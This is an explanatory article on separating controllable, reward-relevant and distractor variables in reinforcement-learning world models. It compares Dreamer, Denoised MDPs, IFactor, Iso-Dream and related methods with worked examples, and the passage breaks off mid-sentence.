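# Separating controllable, reward-relevant and distractor variables in reinforcement-learning state

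## The problem of irrelevant observations and the four groups of state variables

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. An agent that works from camera images receives far more information than its task requires. A robot arm that has to press a button also sees the television behind the desk and the flickering lamps, and if its behaviour comes to depend on either, it can fail when they change. In one causal approach to this problem, researchers treat the image as the product of hidden variables, ask whether the agent's actions change each variable and whether the reward depends on it, and use the answers to decide which variables to drop. The result is a state abstraction, a description of the state that keeps some distinctions and leaves out others. Researchers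 hope that such a description will hold up against moving backgrounds and misleading correlations, and that an agent can reuse it on new tasks.

### Decision processes, latent states and world models

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition function $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards from some time onward,

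$$R_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

An agent with a camera cannot observe $s_t$ directly. It receives an observation $o_t$, an image that depends on $s_t$. We then call $s_t$ a latent state, meaning the hidden variables that generate what the agent observes. This setting is called a partially observed MDP. A single frame can leave out something important, such as the speed of a joint, so the agent usually has to combine several frames. The agent learns an encoder, a function that maps observations to an estimate of the latent state.

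A world model is a learned model that predicts future latent states, and often rewards, from past latent states and actions. The agent can practise inside the model, so it needs fewer trials in the real environment. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built one in *World Models* (2018), with one network to compress images and another to predict what comes next. Dreamer, a later family of agents, learns its policy entirely on trajectories that the world model generates.

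Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, write out the training loss of one member of that family, DreamerV3. Its latent state has a part $h_t$, computed from the previous latent state and action, and a random part $z_t$. The model keeps two probability distributions over $z_t$. The posterior $q$ makes use of the current image, while the prior $p$ predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, before the image arrives. Training minimises the average of

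$$-\ln p(o_t\mid h_t,z_t)\;-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)\;-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when a decoder network can reconstruct the image from the latent state. The next two do the same for the reward and for a flag $c_t$ that marks whether the episode continues. The last term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Weighted by $\beta$, it penalizes any information in the latent state that the model could not have predicted one step earlier. Losses of this form are called variational because the encoder's distribution $q$ approximates an exact posterior that would be impractical to compute.

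### Why reconstruction favours the background

The reconstruction term adds up errors over the whole frame. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives the image a Gaussian distribution of fixed variance $\sigma^2$, so the term equals, up to a constant, the squared error summed over all pixel values and divided by $2\sigma^2$. An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours has 12,288 values. A target of five by five pixels accounts for 75 of them, about 0.6 per cent, even if reaching it is the whole task. A background that fills nine tenths of the frame accounts for about 11,000. The reward contributes a single number per time step. Zhang and colleagues point out that the gradient, the correction that training applies to the network's weights, grows with pixel area regardless of whether the pixels matter to the dynamics. *TaskSense* (2026) and *Contrastive World Models* (2026) start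 from the same diagnosis.

Ha and Schmidhuber saw this effect early, when they compressed game images with a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a short code and reconstructs the image from it. In the shooting game Doom, the network reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls in detail, though the player had no use for it. In a car-racing game, it failed to reproduce the road tiles, which the driver needed. Their paper, *World Models*, suggests training the autoencoder together with a model that predicts rewards. This would focus it on relevant details, but it might then need retraining for each new task, a trade-off that the field still faces.

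Zhang and colleagues built NoisyShape, an environment that makes the bias easier to isolate. A geometric figure appears in front of random video backgrounds. The agent's actions change the figure's shape, size and colour, but its position is chosen at random at every step, so no model can predict it and recording it serves no purpose. The researchers then trained probes, small predictors that try to read a property off the latent state. The probes recovered the position from DreamerV3's latent state almost without error, but information about the shape, which the actions control, collapsed when the model ran forward for 15 steps without new images. The result comes from three random seeds, on a test designed by the inventors of a rival method, but the test isolates the bias cleanly.

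*Segment to Focus* (2026) provides evidence that the loss itself is responsible. It studies models that infer from unlabelled video the action taken between two frames. With the ordinary reconstruction loss, the world model predicted the background video, the camera shake and the random recolouring of the robot in pixel-level detail. When the researchers restricted the loss to a mask around the robot, the model still drew the robot sharply but blurred everything outside the mask.

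### Independent noise and noise with a time course

One response is to drop the decoder and train the latent state only to carry information that helps predict the future. *Contrastive World Models* does this by maximising the mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another) between state-action sequences and features of later images. Whether this removes a distractor, a part of the observation that the agent can ignore without losing reward, depends on how the distractor behaves over time.

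*Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of irrelevant observation. Sensor static is independent from one frame to the next, so it doesn't help predict the next frame, and a purely predictive objective gives no reason to keep it. Geese walking across the background are an example of what the paper calls exogenous noise. The agent's actions don't affect their movement, but their positions in one frame help a great deal in predicting the next. Temporal contrastive learning, for example, trains an encoder to distinguish a frame paired with its true successor from a frame paired with a randomly chosen one. The positions of the geese alone may be enough to identify the true pairs, so an encoder that records the geese and nothing about the agent can reach the lowest possible loss.

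Misra and colleagues prove that temporal contrast and forward modelling (predicting later frames) recover the latent state from video when the only noise is independent. They also prove that when there is exogenous noise as well, learning from video can require exponentially more data than learning from recordings that include the actions. Without action labels, it is hard to tell the agent's movement from irrelevant movement, such as a goose's. In experiments on a grid world and two scenarios of the game ViZDoom, temporal contrast was especially prone to fail once exogenous noise was added. Forward modelling tolerated some of this noise but degraded quickly as it grew. ACRO, which learns from action-labelled recordings, continued to perform well.

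The KL term in Dreamer's loss has a similar weakness, because it penalizes only what the prior cannot predict. A position drawn at random is penalized at every step, although in NoisyShape the reduction in image error evidently outweighed the penalty. Once the model has learned how a continuous video moves, the prior predicts much of it, and the KL term no longer discourages the model from keeping it. Wang and colleagues make the same point about methods that retain only predictive information, which may keep people walking through the background because those people are predictive of the future. StarWM's results fit this account. Its default version, which uses no reward and relies partly on temporal contrast, was the best of the compared methods when the background jumped between random frames. To match or beat the reconstruction-free methods on videos played in order, it also needed reward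 prediction.

Separating what the agent needs from what it can ignore requires information from actions and rewards, because pixel area and predictability don't distinguish the two. Causal graphs give a precise way to use that information.

### Causal graphs over time steps

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another where changing the first variable directly changes the second. For a decision process, each variable has a separate node at every time step. Arrows run from the variables and the action at time $t-1$ to the variables at time $t$, and from the variables at time $t$ to the image and the reward. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point forwards. For example, turning the steering wheel changes the car's direction, which changes its position a moment later, which affects the reward.

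Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$, written $X\perp Y\mid Z$, if learning $X$ does not change the probabilities of $Y$ once $Z$ is known. Two assumptions connect graphs to independence. The Markov condition says that if $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$, then $X\perp Y\mid Z$. A variable blocks a path when it is a link in a chain, as in $X\to Z\to Y$, or a common cause, as in $X\leftarrow Z\to Y$. (The path through a common effect is instead blocked until one conditions on that effect.) Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain only the independences the graph implies. It fails when two influences cancel exactly, for instance when opening a valve fills a tank through one pipe and drains it at the same rate through another. The graph then has arrows leading from the valve to the water level, but the data show no dependence between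 them. If both assumptions hold, one can infer from statistics which arrows exist.

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) states two further requirements. The first is causal sufficiency, which means that the model must include every common cause of the variables it relates. A missing common cause makes variables statistically dependent, which looks as if one influences the other. The second requirement applies to models that predict the next state from an action. Such a model describes the action's effect only if nothing outside the modelled state influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and if every action had some chance of being taken in each state. Otherwise, the prediction may be accurate for the recorded behaviour but wrong for any other behaviour.

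### The four groups

Wang and colleagues introduce the classification with the example of a person who wants to let as much sunlight as possible into a room. Opening the curtain changes the light in the room. It also frightens off a nearby bird, but the bird does not affect the light. The weather affects the light, but the person cannot affect the weather. An aeroplane crossing the sky has no connection to either the person's actions or the goal.

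*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which introduces the IFactor method, applies the same two questions to driving and defines them in terms of a causal graph. A variable at time $t$ is controllable if an arrow reaches it from the action $a_{t-1}$, and reward-relevant if a directed path leads from it to present or future reward. The superscripts $a$ and $r$ mark a variable as controllable and reward-relevant, respectively, and a bar over either letter means the variable lacks that property.

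| Group | Symbol | Curtain example | Driving example | Depends on the last action? | Depends on the return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, reward-relevant | $s^{ar}$ | curtain | own speed, position and direction | yes | yes |
| Uncontrollable, reward-relevant | $s^{\bar a r}$ | weather | surrounding vehicles, weather | no | yes |
| Controllable, reward-irrelevant | $s^{a\bar r}$ | bird | choice of music, ornaments in the car | yes | no |
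| Uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant | $s^{\bar a\bar r}$ | aeroplane | remote scenery | no | no |

The two right-hand columns are statistical tests, and each holds other variables fixed. Under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that a variable $s_{i,t}$ is controllable exactly when

$$s_{i,t}\not\perp a_{t-1}\mid s_{t-1},$$

and reward-relevant exactly when

$$s_{i,t}\not\perp R_t\mid a_{t-1},\,a_t,\,s^{r}_{t-1},$$

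where $s^r$ stands for all the reward-relevant variables together. Each of the four groups corresponds to one combination of the two answers.

Conditioning on the variables after the bar removes misleading correlations. A driver brakes because the car in front is close, so braking and the position of that car are correlated in any recording, even at moments when the braking has had no effect on the car. Conditioning on the previous state removes this correlation, and any dependence that remains must come from the action. The reward test deals with a similar problem. An ornament hanging from the mirror swings when the car turns, and turning affects the return, so the swing correlates with the return. Given the previous reward-relevant variables and the actions, the swing adds no information about the return.

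The tests also need randomness in both the policy and the transitions. If the policy that gathered the data always takes the same action in the same state, the previous state determines the action. No variable can then depend on the action once the previous state is given, so the test classifies every variable as uncontrollable. If the transitions are deterministic, the previous reward-relevant variables and the action determine the present ones, so the reward test finds no relevant variables. Both cases violate faithfulness. A third problem arises if the policy responds to a distractor, as when the driver steers by the swinging ornament. The ornament's swing then helps predict later actions and, through them, the return. Liu and colleagues avoid this by letting actions depend only on reward-relevant variables in their graph. The tests cannot be applied directly to images, because the state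 variables are latent, so IFactor turns the tests into terms of its training loss.

The two papers disagree about which groups to keep. Wang and colleagues argue that the best actions depend only on the controllable, reward-relevant variables, since opening the curtain is the best plan whatever the weather. Liu and colleagues keep all reward-relevant variables, since a driver has to adapt to rain and other cars. Some methods separate variables only by whether they are controllable. *CF-JEPA* (2026) divides the latent state into a controllable and an uncontrollable part and assumes that visual distractors fall in the uncontrollable one. According to the paper, this works well for background pixels and noise but would not capture something that directly interferes with the task, such as an object that blocks the view.

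### Direct and eventual control

The word "controllable" is ambiguous, as the surrounding vehicles in the driving example show. A driver can't steer another car, but cutting into a lane forces the others to yield or close the gap, so the action affects them after a delay, through the driver's own position. A variable is directly controllable if the action changes it at the next time step. It is eventually controllable if the action changes it at some later step, perhaps through other variables. In the graph, direct control is an arrow from the action to the variable, which IFactor tests for, while eventual control requires only a directed path.

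Wang and colleagues use a wider notion of controllability than either. They split off as uncontrollable only the factors that neither influence the controllable variables nor are influenced by them. In their sailing example, no action changes the wind, but the wind moves the boat, so it has to stay with the boat in the part of the model that the agent plans with. The same wind is uncontrollable and reward-relevant by IFactor's test.

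Liu and colleagues illustrate the direct sense with the cartpole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. They added two distractors to the image, neither of which affects the reward. One is a second cartpole in the upper half that moves at random, and the other is a green light below the real cartpole that the agent can make lighter or darker. Each action combines a direction, a force of 10 or 20 newtons and a setting for the light, which gives eight actions. After training, the researchers varied one group of latent variables at a time to see what changed in the decoded image. Varying the uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant group moved the second cartpole, and varying the controllable, reward-irrelevant group changed the light. The real cartpole was split between the two reward-relevant groups, with the cart's position in the controllable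 one and the pole's angle in the uncontrollable one. Liu and colleagues explain that the push acts on the cart in the current step and affects the pole's angle only in the next.

The division was less tidy when Liu and colleagues measured how well the true variables predict the estimated ones, on a scale ($R^2$) where 1 is perfect. The group meant for the cart scored 0.74 against the cart's true position, but also 0.53 against the angle of the pole. The group meant for the pole scored 0.80 against the angle and 0.55 against the cart. Some of this overlap may come from the data, since the cart and pole move together. When they merged the two groups into a single reward-relevant one, the score rose to 0.93. They concede that the right category for a variable can be ambiguous in realistic settings, and for the cartpole they chose the correct categories themselves.

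The answer may not be the only possible one. A force changes velocity before it changes position, so the cart's position should lag behind the push, as the pole's angle does. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues use the same argument to class some of a robot's position information as uncontrollable in one step, because the previous position and velocity determine it. The length of a time step also matters. In many experiments each chosen action runs for two simulator steps, so an effect that takes two simulator steps to arrive looks immediate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their theory. It allows latent variables to influence one another only with a delay, so it breaks down when the frames are far apart compared with the speed of the causes.

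Eventual control is far less sensitive than direct control to the length of the time step, because a path from the action to the pole still exists at a coarser resolution. The difference matters in practice once a method discards a group of variables. A method that dropped everything outside direct control would drop the pole's angle, and no agent can balance a pole without some information about its angle.

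### Two image test-beds

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from two simulated environments, to which Wang and colleagues added distractors of known types. One is the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of tasks with simulated bodies. Wang and colleagues use three of these tasks. In Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, a two-dimensional body has to run or walk, and in Reacher Easy, an arm has to reach a randomly placed ball. Each task comes in four variants.

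The noiseless variant is the original environment. The video-background variant replaces the plain backdrop with natural greyscale videos, which are uncontrollable and reward-irrelevant. The sensor-noise variant keeps the videos, but the brightness of one patch disturbs a sensor used to compute the reward: the cheetah's speed, the height of the walker's torso, or the distance between the arm and its target. This makes the background reward-relevant, although the agent still cannot influence it. The camera-jitter variant also keeps the videos and shifts the whole image along a smooth random path. Because this moves the agent's body within the image, no mask can remove the distractor.

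These additions greatly reduce the returns of an agent whose model reconstructs everything. Wang and colleagues report that an early version of Dreamer earned an average return of 849 over the three noiseless tasks. With video backgrounds it earned 228, with sensor noise 212, and with camera jitter 99. An agent that learned from the simulator's true state instead of images scored between 910 and 920 in every variant. Results varied widely across the five runs, but the drop is several times larger than the variation.

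The other environment, RoboDesk, places a robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks and a handle. Wang and colleagues added a large television playing natural colour videos, and made the lamps flicker, the camera shake and the button's sensor drift. Pressing a green button switches on a small light and shifts the television picture towards green. The agent earns reward for bringing the arm close to the button, for pressing it, and for the greenness of the picture. Wang and colleagues sort the variables into all four groups. They class the arm, the button, the small light and the green hue as controllable and reward-relevant. The blocks and the handle are controllable but irrelevant. The content of the videos and the drift of the button's sensor are uncontrollable but affect the reward, since some videos are greener than others. The lighting and the camera shake are neither controllable nor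 relevant. Even an agent with access to the true state failed to learn the task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the television's likely strong effect on the reward, and they gave that agent a less noisy reward so that it could serve as a reference.

Liu and colleagues instead classify the green hue as controllable but reward-irrelevant, as did their trained model. They reason that the hue adds no information about the reward once the states of the arm and the button are known. Under the path definition this is wrong, because the simulator computes part of the reward from the greenness of the picture, so an arrow runs from hue to reward. The test gives a different result because the button determines the hue, and faithfulness rules out such deterministic links. In RoboDesk an agent can ignore the hue without losing reward as long as the button works. If the button stopped controlling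 the television, or if a new task rewarded some other way of changing the colour, a state description without the hue would omit what is being rewarded.

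## When an uncontrollable variable still matters for the decision

A driver cannot change a traffic light but has to know its colour. A person who wants sunlight indoors cannot change the weather either, but should open the curtain whatever the weather is. Both variables affect the reward and neither responds to actions, so they fall in the same group when variables are sorted only by control and reward. A variable is decision-relevant if the best action depends on its value, which is true of the traffic light but not of the weather.

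### Variables that only add to the reward

Wang and colleagues give a condition under which an agent can safely drop an uncontrollable variable. Let $y$ be that variable and $x$ the part of the latent state that the agent plans with. Then $y$ must evolve by itself, it must not affect $x$, and it may enter the reward only by addition:

$$P(x',y'\mid x,y,a)=P(x'\mid x,a)\,P(y'\mid y),\qquad r=r_x(x)+r_y(y).$$

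A prime marks the next time step. The condition works because the value of an action splits in the same way as the reward. Let $Q(x,y,a)$ be the highest expected return, counted from the next step onward, for an agent that now takes action $a$. This value satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q(x,y,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_x(x')+r_y(y')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',y',a')\big].$$

Try the form $Q(x,y,a)=Q_x(x,a)+W(y)$. In the maximum over $a'$, the term $W(y')$ is the same for every action, so it can move outside, and the equation separates into

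$$Q_x(x,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_x(x')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_x(x',a')\big],\qquad W(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_y(y')+\gamma W(y')\big].$$

Each of these has a solution, and the sum of the two solutions satisfies the original equation. With bounded rewards and $\gamma<1$, the original equation has only one solution, so the sum is the true value. The action that maximises $Q$ therefore also maximises $Q_x$, and it is the same for every $y$.

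If $y$ affected $x$, as the wind affects a boat, $Q_x$ would depend on $y$. If the action affected $y$, $W$ would depend on the action. The argument also assumes that the agent maximises expected return. An agent that instead maximised its chance of reaching a fixed total would need to know how much $y$ had already contributed, because that determines whether it should take risks.

Where the condition holds, the agent can drop $y$ and learn from $r_x$ alone, so fluctuations in $y$ no longer obscure the effect of its actions on the reward. Wang and colleagues train their policies this way.

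### The traffic light

Suppose a light is green or red with equal probability. Going earns 1 on green and −10 on red, and stopping earns 0. An agent that sees the light goes on green and stops on red, for an average of $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0=0.5$. If the agent can't see the light, it has to choose the same way under both colours. Going every time earns $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot(-10)=-4.5$ on average, so its best choice is to stop every time and earn 0.

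The light changes by itself and does not move the car, but it fails the condition on the reward. If the reward were a sum $r_x+r_y$, going would have the same advantage over stopping under both colours. Here the advantage is 1 on green and −10 on red. Suppose we fit the sum anyway, by least squares, to data in which all four combinations of action and colour are equally common. The fitted advantage of going is the average of the two, −4.5, and each of the four predicted rewards is wrong by 2.75. An agent that planned with the fitted $r_x$ would stop at every light, as would an agent that could not see the colour.

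An agent loses nothing by ignoring $y$ as long as, for each $x$, one action is best under every value of $y$. Additive rewards guarantee this, but other rewards can have the property too. For example, the sunlight that enters a room is roughly the brightness outside multiplied by how far the curtain is open. Opening the curtain gains more light on a bright day than on a dull one, so the light is not a sum of a curtain term and a weather term. But opening it never reduces the light, so it is the best action in any weather. The property is fragile, because if opening the curtain took some effort, it might not be worth doing on a dull day, and the weather would become decision-relevant.

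### What Denoised MDPs and IFactor keep

Researchers disagree about which groups of variables to keep. Wang and colleagues, who proposed Denoised MDPs, call only controllable, reward-relevant information useful, while Liu and colleagues give IFactor's policy both the controllable and the uncontrollable reward-relevant variables.

The traffic light refutes Wang and colleagues' claim as a slogan, but their method can handle it. They mention traffic lights as something a driver cannot ignore, and they define "uncontrollable" by the factorised equations above. Their world model has to predict rewards as well as images, with $x$ and $y$ contributing to the reward separately. Putting the light in $y$ would cause the reward errors just calculated, which putting it in $x$ can avoid. The structure allows uncontrollable variables in $x$, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that $x$ could even contain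 the whole state. A well-fitted Denoised MDP therefore puts the light in $x$, where it is available to the policy.

The "well-fitted" condition matters because the training loss penalises information in $x$ more heavily than information in $y$. If the recorded driver almost never ran a red light, the additive model would make few large errors, and the penalty might outweigh them. The agent would then lose information about the light, with no obvious drop in the model's overall accuracy.

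One of Wang and colleagues' test tasks resembles the traffic light. In Reacher Easy, the reward depends on the distance between the arm and a randomly placed ball. No action moves the ball, and the distance is not a sum of an arm term and a ball term, so the policy needs the ball's position. Wang and colleagues list only the agent as controllable and reward-relevant in this task. But their method averaged about 801 over the three noiseless control tasks, each with a maximum of 1,000, so it must have scored at least 400 on Reacher. That score would be hard to reach without the ball's position, which suggests that the learned $x$ contained it.

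Liu and colleagues have the opposite problem, because their set of variables can be larger than necessary for choosing actions. They claim that, under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, the reward-relevant variables are a minimal set sufficient for policy learning. Their proof shows that exactly these variables pass the statistical test of dependence on the return. The set may therefore be minimal for predicting the return, but it does not follow that it is minimal for learning a policy. A variable that merely adds to the reward passes the test, because knowing it improves the prediction of the return, but removing it leaves the best action unchanged.

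The two rules differ on fewer variables than the dispute suggests:

| Uncontrollable variable | How it enters | Changes the best action? | Well-fitted Denoised MDP | IFactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background patch that disturbs the reward sensor | roughly adds to the reward | no | drops it | keeps it |
| Brightness outside the curtain | multiplies the effect of opening it | no | keeps it | keeps it |
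| Traffic light | determines whether going pays | yes | keeps it | keeps it |
| Wind when sailing | moves the boat | yes | keeps it | keeps it |

The patch in the first row comes from the sensor-noise tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. It is only roughly additive because the simulator computes the reward from the sensor reading with a mostly piecewise-linear formula. Wang and colleagues consider the approximation adequate as long as the reading stays within one linear piece.

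If the policy keeps the patch as an input, it can learn to respond to the brightness of the background video, and may then behave differently when the video changes. The patch is still useful elsewhere in IFactor. Like Dreamer, IFactor trains a second network to estimate future returns, and the patch explains part of the reward that this network has to predict. The two networks need not have the same inputs, so an agent could give the patch to the return estimator and withhold it from the policy.

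### Policies retrained on different variables

Liu and colleagues tested their claim on the RoboDesk task with the green button. They used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train new policies on different combinations of the four groups of variables that IFactor had learned. The policy that received both reward-relevant groups had the highest return. Policies that received only the controllable, reward-relevant group or only the reward-irrelevant groups did worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to missing information. Adding the controllable but reward-irrelevant group to the two reward-relevant ones, or using the whole latent state, also lowered the return, which they attribute to redundant inputs.

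IFactor and Denoised MDPs define "controllable" differently, so the poor result for the controllable, reward-relevant group may not contradict Denoised MDPs. In IFactor, a variable is controllable only if the robot controls it directly, so some of the robot's own position can end up in the uncontrollable group. A Denoised MDP keeps the whole arm in $x$. The policy without IFactor's uncontrollable group may have failed because it lacked information about part of the arm. The experiment therefore does not show whether a policy on this desk needs variables the robot cannot influence. The overall scores suggest that it may not, because IFactor and the Denoised MDP earned comparable returns on RoboDesk.

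### The green screen and nearly deterministic links

IFactor classified the screen's green hue as reward-irrelevant. Liu and colleagues say this is because the hue adds no information once the state of the button is known, and they take the classification as confirmation that their reward-relevant set is minimal.

A toy model shows when such an explanation holds. Let $b$ be the state of the button, $g=b+e$ the hue one step later, and $r=g+n$ the reward, where $e$ and $n$ are independent noises with standard deviations $\tau$ and $\omega$. Once $b$ is known, the correlation between hue and reward is

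$$\rho=\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\omega^2}}.$$

If $\tau=0$, the button determines the hue exactly, the correlation is zero and faithfulness fails. For any positive $\tau$, however small, faithfulness strictly holds, but a model trained on finite data can still miss the dependence. If $\tau$ is a hundredth of $\omega$, the correlation is about 0.01, and it takes about $1/\rho^2=10{,}000$ independent samples for chance correlations to shrink to that size. On RoboDesk, the videos on the screen differ in how green they are, which adds this kind of noise to the reward.

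The explanation also holds only if the hue follows the button with a delay, because it refers to the button's present state, whereas IFactor's test holds the previous state fixed. If the screen changed in the same step as the button, and pressing sometimes failed, the hue would indicate whether the latest press had succeeded. It would then help predict the return, and the test should classify it as relevant. IFactor's graph rules out this case because it includes only delayed effects between latent variables.

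The hue does not support the claim of minimality. It is reward-relevant under the definition based on causal paths, but the policy performed best without it, so the full set of reward-relevant variables was larger than the policy needed. Defining relevance through the statistical test instead would avoid this conclusion, but then the test and the causal graph would disagree, which contradicts the proposition.

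### Driving with a forecast of the traffic

Some methods separate the uncontrollable dynamics so that the agent can use them. *Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) builds on Dreamer and gives the world model two branches for the moving parts of the scene. One predicts a controllable state $s$ from the previous state and the action, and the other predicts an uncontrollable state $z$ only from its own past. A third branch extracts the static background from the first few frames. The decoder produces an image for each branch and combines the images with learned masks.

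The action branch might model everything that moves, including what the agent can't control. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues train an inverse model to infer the last action from two successive values of $s$. They also reconstruct the controllable part of the image from a prediction of $s$ made before the current frame arrives, while the reconstruction of the uncontrollable part may use the current frame. The action branch can then reconstruct only what it could predict from past states and actions.

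Because $z$ does not depend on the actions, the agent can predict the other vehicles' movements several steps ahead before it has chosen any action of its own. The policy receives

$$e_t=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\tilde s_t\,\tilde z_{t:t+\tau}^{\top}\big)\,\tilde z_{t:t+\tau}+\tilde s_t,$$

where the tildes mark predicted states and $\tau$ is now the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The softmax turns the match between the present controllable state and each future uncontrollable state into a weight, and the policy sees the weighted average of those futures added to its own state. The forecast contains no information that was not already in the present $z$, from which the model computes it. Its advantage is practical, since the policy network doesn't have to work out for itself where the other cars are heading.

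Iso-Dream separates variables by whether the agent can control them, but the designer decides whether the policy should use the uncontrollable part, $z$. For video backgrounds, Pan and colleagues treat $z$ as noise and let the policy depend on $s$ alone. On four Control Suite tasks with video backgrounds, Iso-Dream scored higher on average than DreamerV2, which has no such separation. It averaged 911 against 655 on Walker Walk, for example, and 659 against 475 on Cheetah Run. The averages come from three random seeds, and on Hopper Stand the spread was so large (746 ± 312 against 260 ± 366) that the comparison is weak. For CARLA, a driving simulator in which the other vehicles make up the uncontrollable part, the policy uses the forecast of $z$, and Pan and colleagues report large improvements over existing methods there as well.

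Its equations also assume that other drivers ignore the agent. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023) relaxes this assumption in a successor, Iso-Dream++, which lets the controllable state influence the uncontrollable one through a "sparse dependency". The paper reports that this change was crucial to the improved driving performance. In its example, the agent decides whether to overtake based on the surrounding vehicles. But if the traffic responds to the agent, the agent can no longer strictly forecast it before choosing an action, because the forecast depends on the choice. The other cars have become eventually controllable, in the sense used for the pole on the cart.

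### Processes that the agent starts and then waits for

A kettle is an even clearer case of delayed control. Once a robot switches it on, the water heats up whatever the robot does next. *EXOPREDICATOR* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls such heating an exogenous process, and notes that in reinforcement learning the term usually refers to variables that the agent can't influence or that are irrelevant to the task. The processes in the paper are relevant to the task and the agent can trigger them, but they then run without further action.

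The ExoPredicator system describes the world with a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether a jug is under the tap. Short programs read these facts from the robot's perceptual input. The system also models processes, each with conditions that start it, conditions that must continue to hold, an effect, and a probability distribution over the delay before the effect. A language model proposes candidate processes from recorded experience, and a Bayesian score selects those that best explain the recordings without unnecessary complexity. The planner can then choose to wait, and it skips to the next moment when a fact changes.

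Liang and colleagues tested the system in five simulated tabletop environments, with one or two training tasks each and 50 new tasks that had more objects and more complex goals. It solved nearly all the new tasks in three environments and over 80 per cent in the other two, in which the robot waters plants and boils water. A planner with hand-written facts and processes, but the same delay for every process, solved almost none. That planner had all the right variables, so it must have failed because its model of when things happen was wrong.

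In the boiling tasks, ExoPredicator learned that water spills if the tap runs with nothing under it, but not that it spills when the jug is full, and some of its plans failed partly for this reason. Liang and colleagues gave the system working skills for picking up, placing and switching, an advantage that an agent learning from camera images alone lacks. Their results therefore provide little evidence about visual distractors, but they do show that a description built around the task's causal processes can carry over to larger problems of the same kind.

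### Moving obstacles and blocked views

Some uncontrollable things violate several of the independence conditions at once. A trolley rolling across a robot's path starts out as part of the background. If the robot hits it, the collision changes how both move and probably reduces reward, and the reduction depends jointly on their positions. A planner that ignored the trolley until contact would react too late to avoid the collision. *CF-JEPA* plans only with the controllable part of its latent state and assumes that the uncontrollable part never affects the controllable part. According to the paper, the model would have to be extended to handle a person working next to the robot.

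The independence requirement can also force a model to keep too much. Suppose the wind moves both a boat and the flags on the shore. The version of Denoised MDPs that Wang and colleagues use in their experiments separates only $x$ and $y$. The wind has to go into $x$ because it moves the boat. The flags then have to go into $x$ too, since $y$ may not depend on anything in $x$, although the boat and the wind would be enough for sailing. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem, in which one process drives both a signal and a noise, and leave a finer factorisation to future work.

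Occlusion is a less obvious case. A person can walk between the camera and the robot without touching the robot or changing its reward, so the additive condition appears to hold. But the derivation assumes the agent knows $x$ when it chooses its action, and the person hides $x$. Even if the robot and the person move independently, their states are dependent given the image, because both affect it. The encoder therefore has to account for the person when interpreting the image, and the policy may need to account for the person too. If the person will be gone in a second, the robot should wait for a clear view, but if a parked trolley is in the same place, the robot might need to move the camera.

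The *CF-JEPA* experiments avoid this problem by using coloured rectangles as distractors, which move along the edges of the image without covering the task. In one task, where a robot arm moves a cube, the success rate stayed the same even when the researchers hid the whole scene. According to the paper, the robot's controller could do that task without the current image, so the test doesn't measure whether it can see past an obstruction.

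## World models with one branch for signal and one for noise

An agent that knows which variables are safe to drop must still find them in an image. One family of world models learns to do this by splitting the latent state into two branches, one for signal and one for noise. The model uses both branches to explain the image, but the policy uses only the signal branch.

### A noise branch that must not predict reward

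In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) first trained Dreamer on Cheetah Run with world models of the usual size, half that size and twice that size. With a plain background, size made little difference, so even the smallest model had room for everything the task required. With a complex background, all three did much worse, but the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that the background used up capacity that the model needed to represent the cheetah.

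Learning from reward alone would discard too much. The centre of mass of a walking humanoid may be enough to predict its reward, but the agent might need the pose of the whole body to choose its next action. Their method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), therefore keeps the reconstruction and adds a second model to absorb what the task doesn't need. The task branch $s^+$ predicts the reward, while the distractor branch $s^-$ must carry no information about it. Both branches receive the agent's actions, but neither influences the other:

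$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=p(s^+_{t+1}\mid s^+_t,a_t)\,p(s^-_{t+1}\mid s^-_t,a_t).$$

Each branch decodes an image of its own, $\hat o^+_t$ or $\hat o^-_t$. Together the two decoders also produce a mask $M_t$, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which mixes the two images:

$$\hat o_t=M_t\odot\hat o^+_t+(1-M_t)\odot\hat o^-_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The distractor branch minimises

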